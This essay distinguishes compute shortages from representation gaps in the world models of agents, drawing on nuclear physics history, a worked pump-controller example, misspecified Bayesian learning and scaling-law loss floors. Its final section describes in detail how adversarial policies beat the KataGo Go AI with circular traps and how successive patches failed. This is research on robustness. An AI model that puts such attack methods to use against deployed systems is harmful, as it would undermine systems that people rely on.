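# When an AI agent overlooks something: too little computation or a variable missing from its world model

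## Two ways to overlook something

Anything that chooses its actions by predicting their results can overlook a danger in two ways. It may stop calculating too soon, so that it never reaches a result that its own knowledge implied. Or its picture of the world may have no place for the thing that matters, and then it can calculate for as long as it likes and still miss it. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers keep giving AI systems more computation, and computation alone cures only the error of stopping too soon. Whether the other error also shrinks as systems grow more capable is a question for evidence. (In AI safety "oversight" usually means the supervision of AI systems by people. The subject here is overlooking.)

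American weapons physicists faced two questions in the 1940s and 1950s that seem to show the contrast. During the Second World War, some of them asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere by heating the air until nitrogen nuclei fused and heated the air around them. They already knew about these fusion reactions. Such a burn spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses, mostly as radiation from its electrons, and physicists could calculate both rates. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so Los Alamos physicists writing up the argument in 1946 assumed close to the worst case, a reaction at every encounter. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew before the first nuclear test, in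 July 1945, that ignition was impossible.

The other question was how large an explosion the Castle Bravo device would make. The United States set it off at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, and it yielded 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a range of four to eight. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, count about 665 residents who received excessive doses of radiation.

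The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium (forms of the element with different weights). They counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to be "essentially inert", in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's words. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 apart and release tritium too. On this account, Bravo is the counterpart of the ignition question, because more arithmetic on a model in which lithium-7 does nothing would have produced the same low figure, only more precisely.

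That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), writing from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They grant that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Enough was on record by 1954 that the designers should have expected it to yield tritium, but one of the first papers to measure the reaction appeared on the day of the test, and its estimate, which covered only one route to tritium, was about a seventh of the modern value. By July a Los Alamos report had come close to the figure that physicists accept today. Yet when Bates and Chadwick's colleagues simulated the Bravo device with modern Los Alamos codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a separate check with Livermore's codes gave similar results. The paper doesn't print the numbers, so outsiders have to take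 this partly on trust, but agreement between two laboratories' codes is better evidence than a much-repeated story. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations that relate the pressure, density and temperature of the materials, and they concede that the real reason may never be known.

The designers had a poor account of lithium-7 and got the yield badly wrong, but the first mistake may have had little to do with the second. Something missing from a model is easy to spot afterwards and tempting to blame, so sorting errors properly takes definitions and a test.

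### The definitions and the two test questions

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on their likely results, such as a person, a program, or a team of bomb designers. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. A variable is a feature of the world that can take different values, such as temperature or whether a person is in the road.

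A compute shortage is an error that the agent would have avoided by calculating more, with the same world model and the same information. In a representation gap, the world model has no variable, category or relation for something that decides the outcome. Every model leaves out nearly everything, so an omission counts as a gap only if it changes the result. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the features that matter at the precision the task requires. By that standard, Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, although it is not strictly correct.

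Two questions sort a given error:

- The computation question: would more computation with the same model have prevented the error?
- The variable question: would the missing variable, with the same amount of computation, have prevented it?

Adding a variable includes adding its connections to the rest of the model, because an unconnected variable wouldn't change the model's predictions. The agent must also have had enough computation to keep the variable up to date. Otherwise one could add a variable that holds the right answer, and every error would count as a missing variable.

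| More computation would have prevented it | The missing variable would have prevented it | Diagnosis | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Compute shortage | A chess player who knows all the rules does not look four moves ahead and loses her queen. |
| No | Yes | Representation gap | A traveller plans a connection to the minute, unaware that the clocks go forward that night. |
| Yes | Yes | Either remedy works | A shopkeeper runs out of milk. Going back through every receipt would have warned him, and so would a running count of the cartons left. |
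| No | No | A wrong value, bad luck, or an error that needs both remedies at once | A cook copies down the wrong oven temperature and burns the cake. |

The shopkeeper's case is hard to classify because the receipts already imply the count of cartons. The count summarizes them so that the answer takes less computation to reach. Someone who tries only one of the two remedies, and finds that it works, will name the error after that remedy.

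The two questions have different answers under the two accounts of Bravo. If the familiar story were true, more computation would not have caught the error but adding lithium-7's reactions would have, which would make it a representation gap. If Bates and Chadwick are right, a model with the correct lithium-7 reactions would still have predicted far too small an explosion, so lithium-7 was not the missing variable. The cause remains unknown, so nobody can say whether more computation would have helped.

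The bottom row of the table lists errors that observers easily mistake for gaps. One is a variable that the model includes but gives the wrong value. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used Imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. The model included the right quantities, but their values were wrong. A wrong value and a gap can produce the same prediction. A bomb model that includes the break-up of lithium-7 but sets its rate to zero has a wrong value, while a model that omits the reaction has a gap, and both predict the same yield. A new measurement can correct the wrong value, but filling the gap requires adding a term to the equations. Bates and Chadwick describe the treatment of lithium-7 in the early 1950s only as very crude, which could refer to either error.

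Chance is another. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain has overlooked nothing when it rains, as long as it rains on about one in ten such days. We need a long record of forecasts, rather than one rainy day, to tell whether they are sound. People can also mistake an oversight for bad luck. A gambler who has never considered that dice can be loaded will blame luck when he loses to loaded dice.

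Ord and colleagues divide the ways a scientific argument can fail somewhat differently, into faults of theory, model and calculation. Their faults of theory and model are mostly gaps in the sense used here, but their faults of calculation are a mixture. These include the mistaken units on the Mars mission and the errors of computer simulations that divide space into a grid and estimate what happens between the grid points. A finer grid would reduce many of the simulation errors without changing the equations, and to that extent they are compute shortages.

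A case is borderline when a modeller knows about a variable but leaves it out for lack of memory or time. For example, a physicist predicting an asteroid's path might include only the asteroid and the Earth, dropping Jupiter because her computer cannot handle it before the deadline. If Jupiter turns out to matter, the questions above classify the error as a representation gap, because running the two-body model for longer would not have brought Jupiter in. Yet a faster computer would have let her build the better model. It is sensible to classify the error by the model in use when it happened and to record the reason for the omission separately. The physicist's error is then a representation gap caused by a shortage of computation. Such cases are common, since an agent smaller than the world it acts in has to leave most of that world out of its model.

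### Misspecification and novelty

Gaps have two sources, and they leave different traces in the data from which an agent learns.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its adjustable parts matches the process that produces the data. Suppose a power company uses a straight line to predict a town's electricity use from the outdoor temperature. People use power for heating in winter and cooling in summer, so the true relation is U-shaped, and no straight line can fit it, whatever its slope or height. The company is using the right variable but the wrong relation. Year after year, its forecasts are too low on the coldest and hottest days. More records of the same kind won't make the line fit, but an analyst who studies the errors can see the pattern and replace the line with a curve.

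The other source is novelty. The deciding feature was absent or constant in everything the agent learned from, so the data contain no information about its effect. If nobody in a town has ever owned an electric car, ten years of perfect forecasts can't show what will happen in the first winter when every household charges one overnight. There is no pattern of past errors to study, and even a very flexible model could fit the records exactly and still fail, so the missing knowledge has to come from outside those records.

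*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may come to rely on colour alone. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, because nothing in its training pictures indicated that colour could mislead. The features supplied to the program included the shape of the nose and the presence of whiskers, so it had the data for a better answer but did not use it. If every picture had shown only a patch of fur, those features would have been missing, and retraining on such pictures could not have recovered them. In both cases the finished program has not learned how noses relate to species, but a few pictures of white dogs would fix the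 problem in the first case and help much less in the second.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Not every piece of ignorance catches an agent unprepared. A known unknown is something the agent does not know but can name and allow for. The rate at which nitrogen nuclei react was a known unknown for the physicists of 1946, and they allowed for it by assuming a rate that exaggerated the danger. An unknown unknown is something the agent cannot allow for because it has not conceived of it. When Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth in the nineteenth century from its temperature and its conduction of heat, he arrived at 20 to 40 million years. He made no allowance for the heat of radioactive decay, since nobody had discovered radioactivity. (Whether that heat alone would have put his figure right is a separate matter, as Bravo teaches. It was in any case not a thing he could have listed among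 his doubts.)

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same two terms for something easier to measure. They call a program's low-confidence errors known unknowns and its high-confidence errors unknown unknowns. Their second category is broader than the one defined here, because a program can also be confidently wrong about a feature that it does represent. It is still useful because a confident error gives the program no internal signal that something is wrong. Their method therefore relies on an outside source of correct answers, such as a human labeller. It groups the confident predictions by similarity, obtains the true labels for a few cases in each group, and then samples mostly from the groups where errors turn up, while still occasionally sampling the others. The method worked on several text and image tasks, but they state that it assumes the recorded features can distinguish the faulty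 cases from the rest. They note that if those features are missing, no method of this kind can do better than searching blindly.

An agent can still make a general allowance for whatever it has not thought of. Ord and colleagues show how with a short piece of probability theory. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

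A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. This correction hardly matters for less extreme estimates, and an unnoticed flaw could equally have made the risk look too large.

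The physicists of 1946 ended with a similar reservation in words, admitting a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed, and they asked for further work. An agent with such a reservation knows to be careful but not where to look. A bomb designer in February 1954 could have put the chance of a serious flaw in the yield calculation at one in ten and still not known whether to re-measure the lithium or recheck the equations for the materials.

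## A worked example: a pump controller whose model ignores temperature

Suppose a program decides each morning whether to run a water pump. A day of running earns 1 and a failure costs 20. The pump fails on 1 per cent of warm days and 50 per cent of cold ones, and one day in a hundred is cold. The example is invented, so we know every number exactly, which is never the case after a real accident.

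Running the pump has a positive expected result as long as the chance of failure is below 5 per cent, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. The expected result is 1 − 20 × 0.01 = +0.80 on a warm day and 1 − 20 × 0.50 = −9 on a cold day. An idle pump earns nothing. The best policy is therefore to run the pump on warm days and leave it off on cold ones, which requires only a reading from a thermometer on the wall.

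The first controller's model contains a single number, the overall failure rate. It never uses the thermometer, because nothing in the model depends on temperature. The rate it learns is the average over both kinds of day:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0149, or 1.49 per cent.

After 100 days, the standard error of its estimate (roughly, how far the estimate is likely to be from the true average) is 0.012, almost as large as the rate. After a million days, it is 0.00012. By then the controller predicts a gain of 1 − 20 × 0.0149 = 0.70 a day, so it runs the pump every day. Over a ten-day cold spell, it predicts a gain of 7 but loses 90 on average.

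With the extra data, the controller's estimate of the average failure rate is almost perfect. It earns about 256 a year, as predicted, but the best policy would have earned about 289. The controller loses the difference by applying the average failure rate to cold days, when failure is more likely. This error is a representation gap, which more computation would not correct. If the controller simulated a million days from its own model, it would still count failures on 1.49 per cent of them. Adding temperature and its link to failure to the model would lead the controller to stop the pump on the first cold morning, and would require only one extra look-up.

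A second controller has the right model, a simulator that takes the day's temperature and returns "fails" or "runs" with the correct probability. The controller cannot read that probability directly, so it simulates the coming day K times, uses the share of simulated failures as its estimate, and runs the pump if the estimate is below 5 per cent. If K is no larger than 20, a single simulated failure keeps the pump off, so on a cold day the controller errs only if all K simulations return "runs", which happens with probability 0.5 to the power K.

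| Simulated days (K) | Chance of running the pump on a cold day | Expected result per cold day | Chance of leaving it off on a warm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −4.50 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | −0.28 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | −0.01 | 9.6% |
| 100 | practically nil | 0.00 | 0.3% |

This error comes from too little computation, and ten simulations nearly eliminate it. The last column shows a side effect of the crude rule. Running a few more simulations makes a stray simulated failure on a warm day more likely, and needless stops become rare only once K is large enough that one failure leaves the estimate under 5 per cent. Both errors vanish with enough computation, whereas the first controller would run the pump on every cold day however much it computed.

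### Where belief settles when the truth is not an option

It may seem odd that a million days of experience do not push the first controller towards the truth. Suppose it learns by Bayes' rule. It begins with some weight on every possible failure rate. Each day it multiplies the weight of each rate by the probability which that rate gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, write the weight on a set B of hypotheses after n observations as

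Πₙ(B) = ∫_B ∏ p(Xᵢ) dΠ(P) / ∫ ∏ p(Xᵢ) dΠ(P),

where Π is the starting belief, p(Xᵢ) is the probability that hypothesis P gives to the i-th observation, and the lower integral runs over every hypothesis in the model. A hypothesis outside the model appears in neither integral, so no evidence can raise its weight above zero.

What happens instead depends on a measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P₀ is the true distribution and P a hypothesis, then

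KL(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(x) ln [P₀(x) / P(x)].

KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ) is the average, over outcomes drawn from the truth P₀, of how much more log-probability P₀ gave to the outcome than the hypothesis P_θ did. It equals zero only if the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, even if the model is wrong, belief ends up inside the set of hypotheses θ for which this divergence is smallest. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast belief concentrates.

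This follows from the product above. If one hypothesis is farther from the truth than another by δ nats per observation, its probability relative to the other's typically falls by a factor of about e^(nδ) after n observations. For the pump, a failure rate of 1 per cent is farther from the truth than 1.49 per cent by 0.00105 nats a day. A typical record of 1,000 days favours 1.49 per cent by about three to one, and one of 10,000 days by tens of thousands to one. So as evidence accumulates, the controller moves away from 1 per cent, which is the correct rate on 99 days out of 100, and towards 1.49 per cent, which is not the correct rate on any day.

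The nearest set can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk showed that belief then need not settle on one of them. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but allows only two possibilities, that heads comes up a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Both are equally far from the truth. Five more heads than tails make the agent favour the second by 243 to 1, and five more tails than heads reverse the odds. As the lead changes, the agent keeps moving between near-certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. The pump controller's belief does narrow to one value. Its model has a single failure rate and so belongs to the class of exponential models, which Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found to be well behaved under mild assumptions.

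These theorems concern an observer of the data, but an agent's actions can change the data it sees. A controller that stopped the pump after a bad first month would collect no more failures to learn from. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study agents that act, observe the consequence and update a possibly wrong model by Bayes' rule. They note that these agents' actions do not always converge.

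### The floor under prediction loss

Ignoring temperature also worsens the controller's forecasting score. A standard score for a probability forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. A controller that forecasts a 1.49 per cent chance of failure every day loses 0.015 nats on a day without failure and 4.21 on a day with one. Its average loss is 0.0775 nats a day, and no other single rate would do better. A controller that uses the thermometer, forecasting 1 per cent on warm days and 50 per cent on cold ones, averages 0.0624. The difference of 0.0151 nats is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth, temperature included, and the nearest single-rate model.

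That difference is small for an error that carries a penalty of 9 on every cold day. About 94 per cent of it comes from the one day in a hundred that is cold, when the first controller's average loss is 2.11 nats and the second's is 0.69. On warm days their losses are nearly equal. Someone comparing average scores could easily take the first controller for a slightly worse forecaster and miss that all the harm falls on the cold days.

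Developers of language models estimate a floor of the same kind. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and developers score it with the same logarithmic loss. The best-known formula for how the loss falls comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. According to the paper, E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same description. An earlier analysis, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative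 Modeling* (2020), divided the loss similarly, into an irreducible part that estimates the entropy of the data and a reducible part that approximates the divergence between data and model.

The word "irreducible" suggests that no system could do better. For the pump that would be wrong. An analyst who plotted the first controller's loss against its days of experience would see the curve level off at 0.0775 and might call that figure irreducible, although a thermometer brings it down to 0.0624. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the relevant identity:

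loss = H(Y | X) + KL.

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about the output Y once the system has the input X, and the second term is the average divergence between the truth and the model. According to Majumdar's analysis, more parameters and training data reduce only the divergence. Extra context, such as a document the system looks up, can also lower H(Y | X), except for the part that depends on taste or judgement and has no fixed answer. The thermometer provides this kind of context. Majumdar's derivation of how fast the loss falls requires strong assumptions about the structure of language tasks, but the identity holds without them.

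Measurements on English text support this. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to estimate how many bits it takes to specify the next character, given the text before it. Shannon had concluded from guessing games with human subjects that this number levels off after about 100 characters. For a large collection of web pages, the models' estimates were still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, although for poetry they did seem to level off. An estimate of E therefore applies only to a particular context length. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.593 bits per byte for 512 bytes of context, extrapolated from published models, the best of which had reached 0.638.

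The floor depends on the family of models as well as on the inputs. Suppose an engineer connects the thermometer to the first controller but adds no term that links the reading to failure. The input now includes temperature, so the uncertainty remaining given the input is 0.0624 nats. The controller's loss stays at 0.0775 because a model with a single rate cannot use the reading. In general, a loss curve flattens at the sum of the uncertainty that the inputs leave and the distance from the truth to the nearest model in the family. The curve alone does not show how much each contributes.

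Even the sum is hard to estimate from the runs researchers can afford. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits to six language models with and without the constant, and the resulting scaling exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports two formulas for the loss of models trained on program code, one implying a limit well above zero and the other a limit close to zero. A fitted E is therefore weak evidence about what must remain unpredictable.

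Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and argue that nobody can ever know that prediction error has reached its true floor. They divide this error into faults in the measured features, the measured outcome and the form of the model, plus genuine randomness. They point out that error that looks random with one set of features may vanish with another. This applies even to the second controller, because a sensor for ice in the intake pipe might move its 50 per cent close to 0 or 100 per cent on most cold days.

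### What could reveal the gap

The pattern of the errors may expose the missing variable even when the average loss is low. Suppose that cold days come in spells of ten. The first controller's model treats each day as independent of the last. But about a third of failures happen on cold days, and the day after a cold day is usually cold too, so the pump fails on about 16 per cent of the days that follow a failure, more than ten times the overall rate. A single cold spell brings five failures on average, while under the model the chance of five or more failures in ten days is about one in six million. Anyone who looked at the dates of the failures would see that something was wrong. Even without temperature, a model that recorded only whether the pump had failed the day before would help, because 16 per cent is well over the 5 per cent limit.

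If the cold days instead fall singly and at random, the failures do not cluster. A pump with a constant failure rate of 1.49 per cent would produce a statistically identical sequence, so no test on the list of failures alone can find a fault. Finding it requires comparing the list with the thermometer readings, which shows that a third of the failures happen on the cold days, though these make up 1 per cent of all days.

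The hardest case is novelty, where the record contains no cold days. With ten-day spells, roughly nine out of ten 100-day records have none. The controller's estimate of the failure rate then tends towards 1 per cent, and it expects +0.80 a day, which is correct for every day it has seen. Even a controller whose model includes temperature would learn nothing about cold days from such a record, because every possible cold-day failure rate fits the data equally well, so its initial belief about that rate would not change. But when the cold arrives, it can detect that the reading is outside the range on record, recognise that it doesn't know the failure rate for that day, and leave the pump off until someone has checked. The first controller gets no such warning, because it would have to acquire the concept of temperature before it could interpret an unusual reading.

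Engineers often face this case because they most want predictions where they have no observations. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) accept that a good fit to the record is no evidence about conditions outside it. But they think extrapolation can still be justified if the model combines well-established theory with less reliable parts, and those parts are used only within the range where they have been tested. For example, an engineer could measure how the pump's seals stiffen in a cold room and combine the result with the known physics of freezing water to get a reasonable forecast for a cold day before the pump had ever run on one. But the method is meant for models with known sources of error, and the engineer would test the seals in a cold room only if someone already suspected that temperature mattered.

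*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) reviews how machine-learning models in particle physics and astronomy can fit the data for the wrong reasons. Its standard for a well-specified model is deliberately strict. The model must reproduce the true process's data and also contain its hidden variables and causes. By that standard, the single-rate model is misspecified even when cold days come one at a time and the model reproduces the list of failures perfectly.

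Two kinds of misspecification in the review closely match the two controllers. Structural misspecification, as in the first controller, means that the model lacks a variable or has the wrong relation or causes. Numerical misspecification, as in the second, comes from approximations such as a coarse grid or a small number of simulated samples. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note that modellers usually introduce numerical approximations knowingly, so in principle these are known unknowns. The second controller's designer knows that five simulations are few and can allow for it. Structural faults are often harder to diagnose because the model may appear to fit. The review also covers wrong assumptions about the statistical form of the data, such as the shape of the noise, and distortions from the measuring instruments.

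Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe three families of tests, and the pump shows what each can do:

- Goodness-of-fit tests compare real data with data that the model generates. One version trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Given single days, the classifier could do no better than guess, since both sets contain failures at the same rate. Given ten-day stretches, it would soon pick out the clusters.
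- Data splitting checks whether the model holds in separate parts of the data. Two random halves of the pump's record would both show about 1.49 per cent. A split between winter and summer would expose the difference, which is why the review recommends splitting along physically meaningful lines.
- Closure tests run the method on artificial data from a known law. If the engineers generate failures at a constant 1.49 per cent, the first controller will recover that figure and pass. The test confirms its arithmetic and shares its blind spot.

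No combination of such tests can confirm a model, because two different mechanisms can produce the same data. A pass means only that these tests found no difference on this record. A failure is more informative, but it rarely identifies the faulty part. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the cause was faulty timing equipment. In 1998 two teams measuring how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing found that it was speeding up, which led to the discovery of dark energy. Five pump failures in ten days would rule out the single rate, but a bad batch of oil could explain them just as well as the cold could.

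Adding a safety margin to the forecast is a poor substitute for finding the cause. If the first controller doubled its estimated failure rate, the result would be 2.98 per cent, still below 5, and it would run the pump through the cold spell as before. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn more generally that added uncertainty may not cover sources of error that nobody anticipated. They see more promise in having AI systems generate and test many alternative models, which people seldom have time to do. Such a system could try temperature, humidity and the age of the oil in turn. It would probably identify temperature quickly if the record included cold days, but without them it could only add temperature to a list of things that might matter.

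## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge circular groups of stones

Programs that play the board game Go combine an exact model with a faulty one, whereas each pump controller had a single fault. The programs apply the rules perfectly, but they also rely on a learned judgement of who is winning, and extra computation only partly makes up for errors in that judgement.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

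### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. He explains how it works in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo's main component is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers that the program learns from data. Given a board position, the network produces a list of plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

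KataGo then checks these first guesses by search. It plays the suggested moves on an internal board, applies the rules exactly, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. In each step of the search, called a visit, the program follows a line of moves it has already examined, adds a new position at the end, and uses the network's evaluation of that position to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Moves that have looked good so far get most of the later visits. For training, KataGo plays millions of games against itself, and the network learns to predict which moves the search chose and which player won.

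KataGo's world model therefore has two parts. The rules determine exactly what each move does to the board, and the network's evaluation stands in for all the play that the search does not reach. The evaluation would not matter if the search could follow every line to the end of the game, but the search can't do this in practice because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### The circular trap

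In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position while planning its moves, but it could not see the network's weights. The first version won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the protected program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken, and it found a weakness that no simple rule has fixed.

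The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the method. The attacker forms a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. According to Wang and colleagues, it typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game. That confidence collapses shortly before the attacker captures the ring, often only one move before, and the loss of so many stones decides the game.

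The attacker loses to human amateurs. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. People have since used circular attacks to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

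### How much search helps

Search in KataGo is roughly equivalent to longer reasoning in a language model, and Wang and colleagues measured how much it protects the program. The attacker used 600 visits per move for every result in the table. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
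| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Going from there to ten million multiplies the search by about 2,440, which is 3.39 tenfold steps. The attacker's win rate fell by 25.3 points over those steps, so each tenfold increase in search bought

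25.3 / 3.39 ≈ 7.5 points.

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 12, and the drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance. There are too few measurements to establish a straight-line decline, but if the decline did continue that way, KataGo would need about three more tenfold increases in visits to win half its games. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so those increases would bring the time to more than a month per move.

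The second pump controller needed only ten simulations because each was an independent draw from a correct model, so the errors averaged out. KataGo's visits all use the same network, so they share its errors. If the network rates the ring as safe, it does so in nearly every position that the search reaches before the capture, and averaging a million of these evaluations doesn't correct the mistake. The evaluations also steer the search, so moves that would rescue the ring get few visits because they seem unnecessary. The search gets correct information mainly from lines that continue to the capture, when the rules remove the stones from the board. With more visits, it reaches more of these lines, and does so earlier in the game, which would explain why additional search helps, but only slowly.

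The attacker does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo. When KataGo uses ten million visits per move, the attacker examines less than a ten-thousandth as many positions, and raising the attacker's search above 600 visits did not improve its results.

### A count that goes round in circles

Wu has proposed an explanation for the network's mistake, most fully in his comments on a 2023 discussion post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, meaning each layer combines information from a point on the board with information from adjacent points. Information about a distant stone therefore moves one step per layer. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the chain of stones. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from the stone to its east, it passes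 a total of four to the west.

This works for any group that branches like a tree. On a ring, the running total can travel back to where it started and be counted again. If a ring has five liberties left, the count is five after one circuit, ten after two and fifteen after three, so a group in serious danger appears to have plenty of liberties. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is a more complicated procedure to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. The simpler count is right in the other games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

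Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. In one set of examples, he compared a ring that enclosed an opposing group with similar positions where the opposing group was still surrounded but the ring had a break in it. The network consistently misjudged the complete rings but not the broken ones, whether the liberties lay outside the ring or between the two groups. The error therefore seems to depend on the ring being complete, but the comparison does not show how the network goes wrong. Wu said he was over 70 per cent confident that the combination of local layers and rare examples was the main cause, and that he had no direct confirmation of the counting mechanism.

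Wang and colleagues found evidence inside the network that is compatible with his account. They compared its internal signals for two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The signals were similar up to layer 25, but a few diverged sharply at layer 26. Later training on circular positions changed the same few signals. The fault therefore seems fairly localized, but nobody has shown that those signals are liberty counts.

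### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games began with a circular attack already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits a move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it won 47 per cent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move and 17.5 per cent of 40 games when it used 100,000, still by capturing circular groups.

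Researchers kept finding new attacks as Wu added more positions to the training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that won 65 per cent of games against the strongest network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to the training too, but another attacker, which builds larger, oblong rings, then won 56 per cent of its games against the network of May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

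Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic repair, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In each round, 18 per cent of the defender's training games were against the latest attacker. With a modest amount of search, each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the most recent one. The defenders therefore did not forget how to avoid rings in one corner of the board while learning to avoid them in another, a failure that one commentator on Wu's explanation had imagined. But the next attacker always found a ring with a different size, place or interior, and the last attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. These variations barely differ in difficulty for a human player, but the defender's learning did not carry over from one to the next.

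This suggests that the defender learned many particular kinds of ring but not the general concept. The repairs still had some value. A new attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training the defender against known attacks also took relatively little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much in the nine-round contest, so a faster way to find them might allow much broader training.

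### Changing the network

Local layers are not necessary for the weakness, though they might make it worse. Tseng and colleagues tested their role by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which information from any part of the board can reach any other part within a single layer. They estimated that it played at the level of top human professionals with 32,768 visits. An attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

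*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which the type of network did make a difference. Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of three of its convolutional blocks. Each then played 720 games against the original attacker, 30 from each of 24 positions with a ring already on the board. The attacker won 70 per cent of the games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one.

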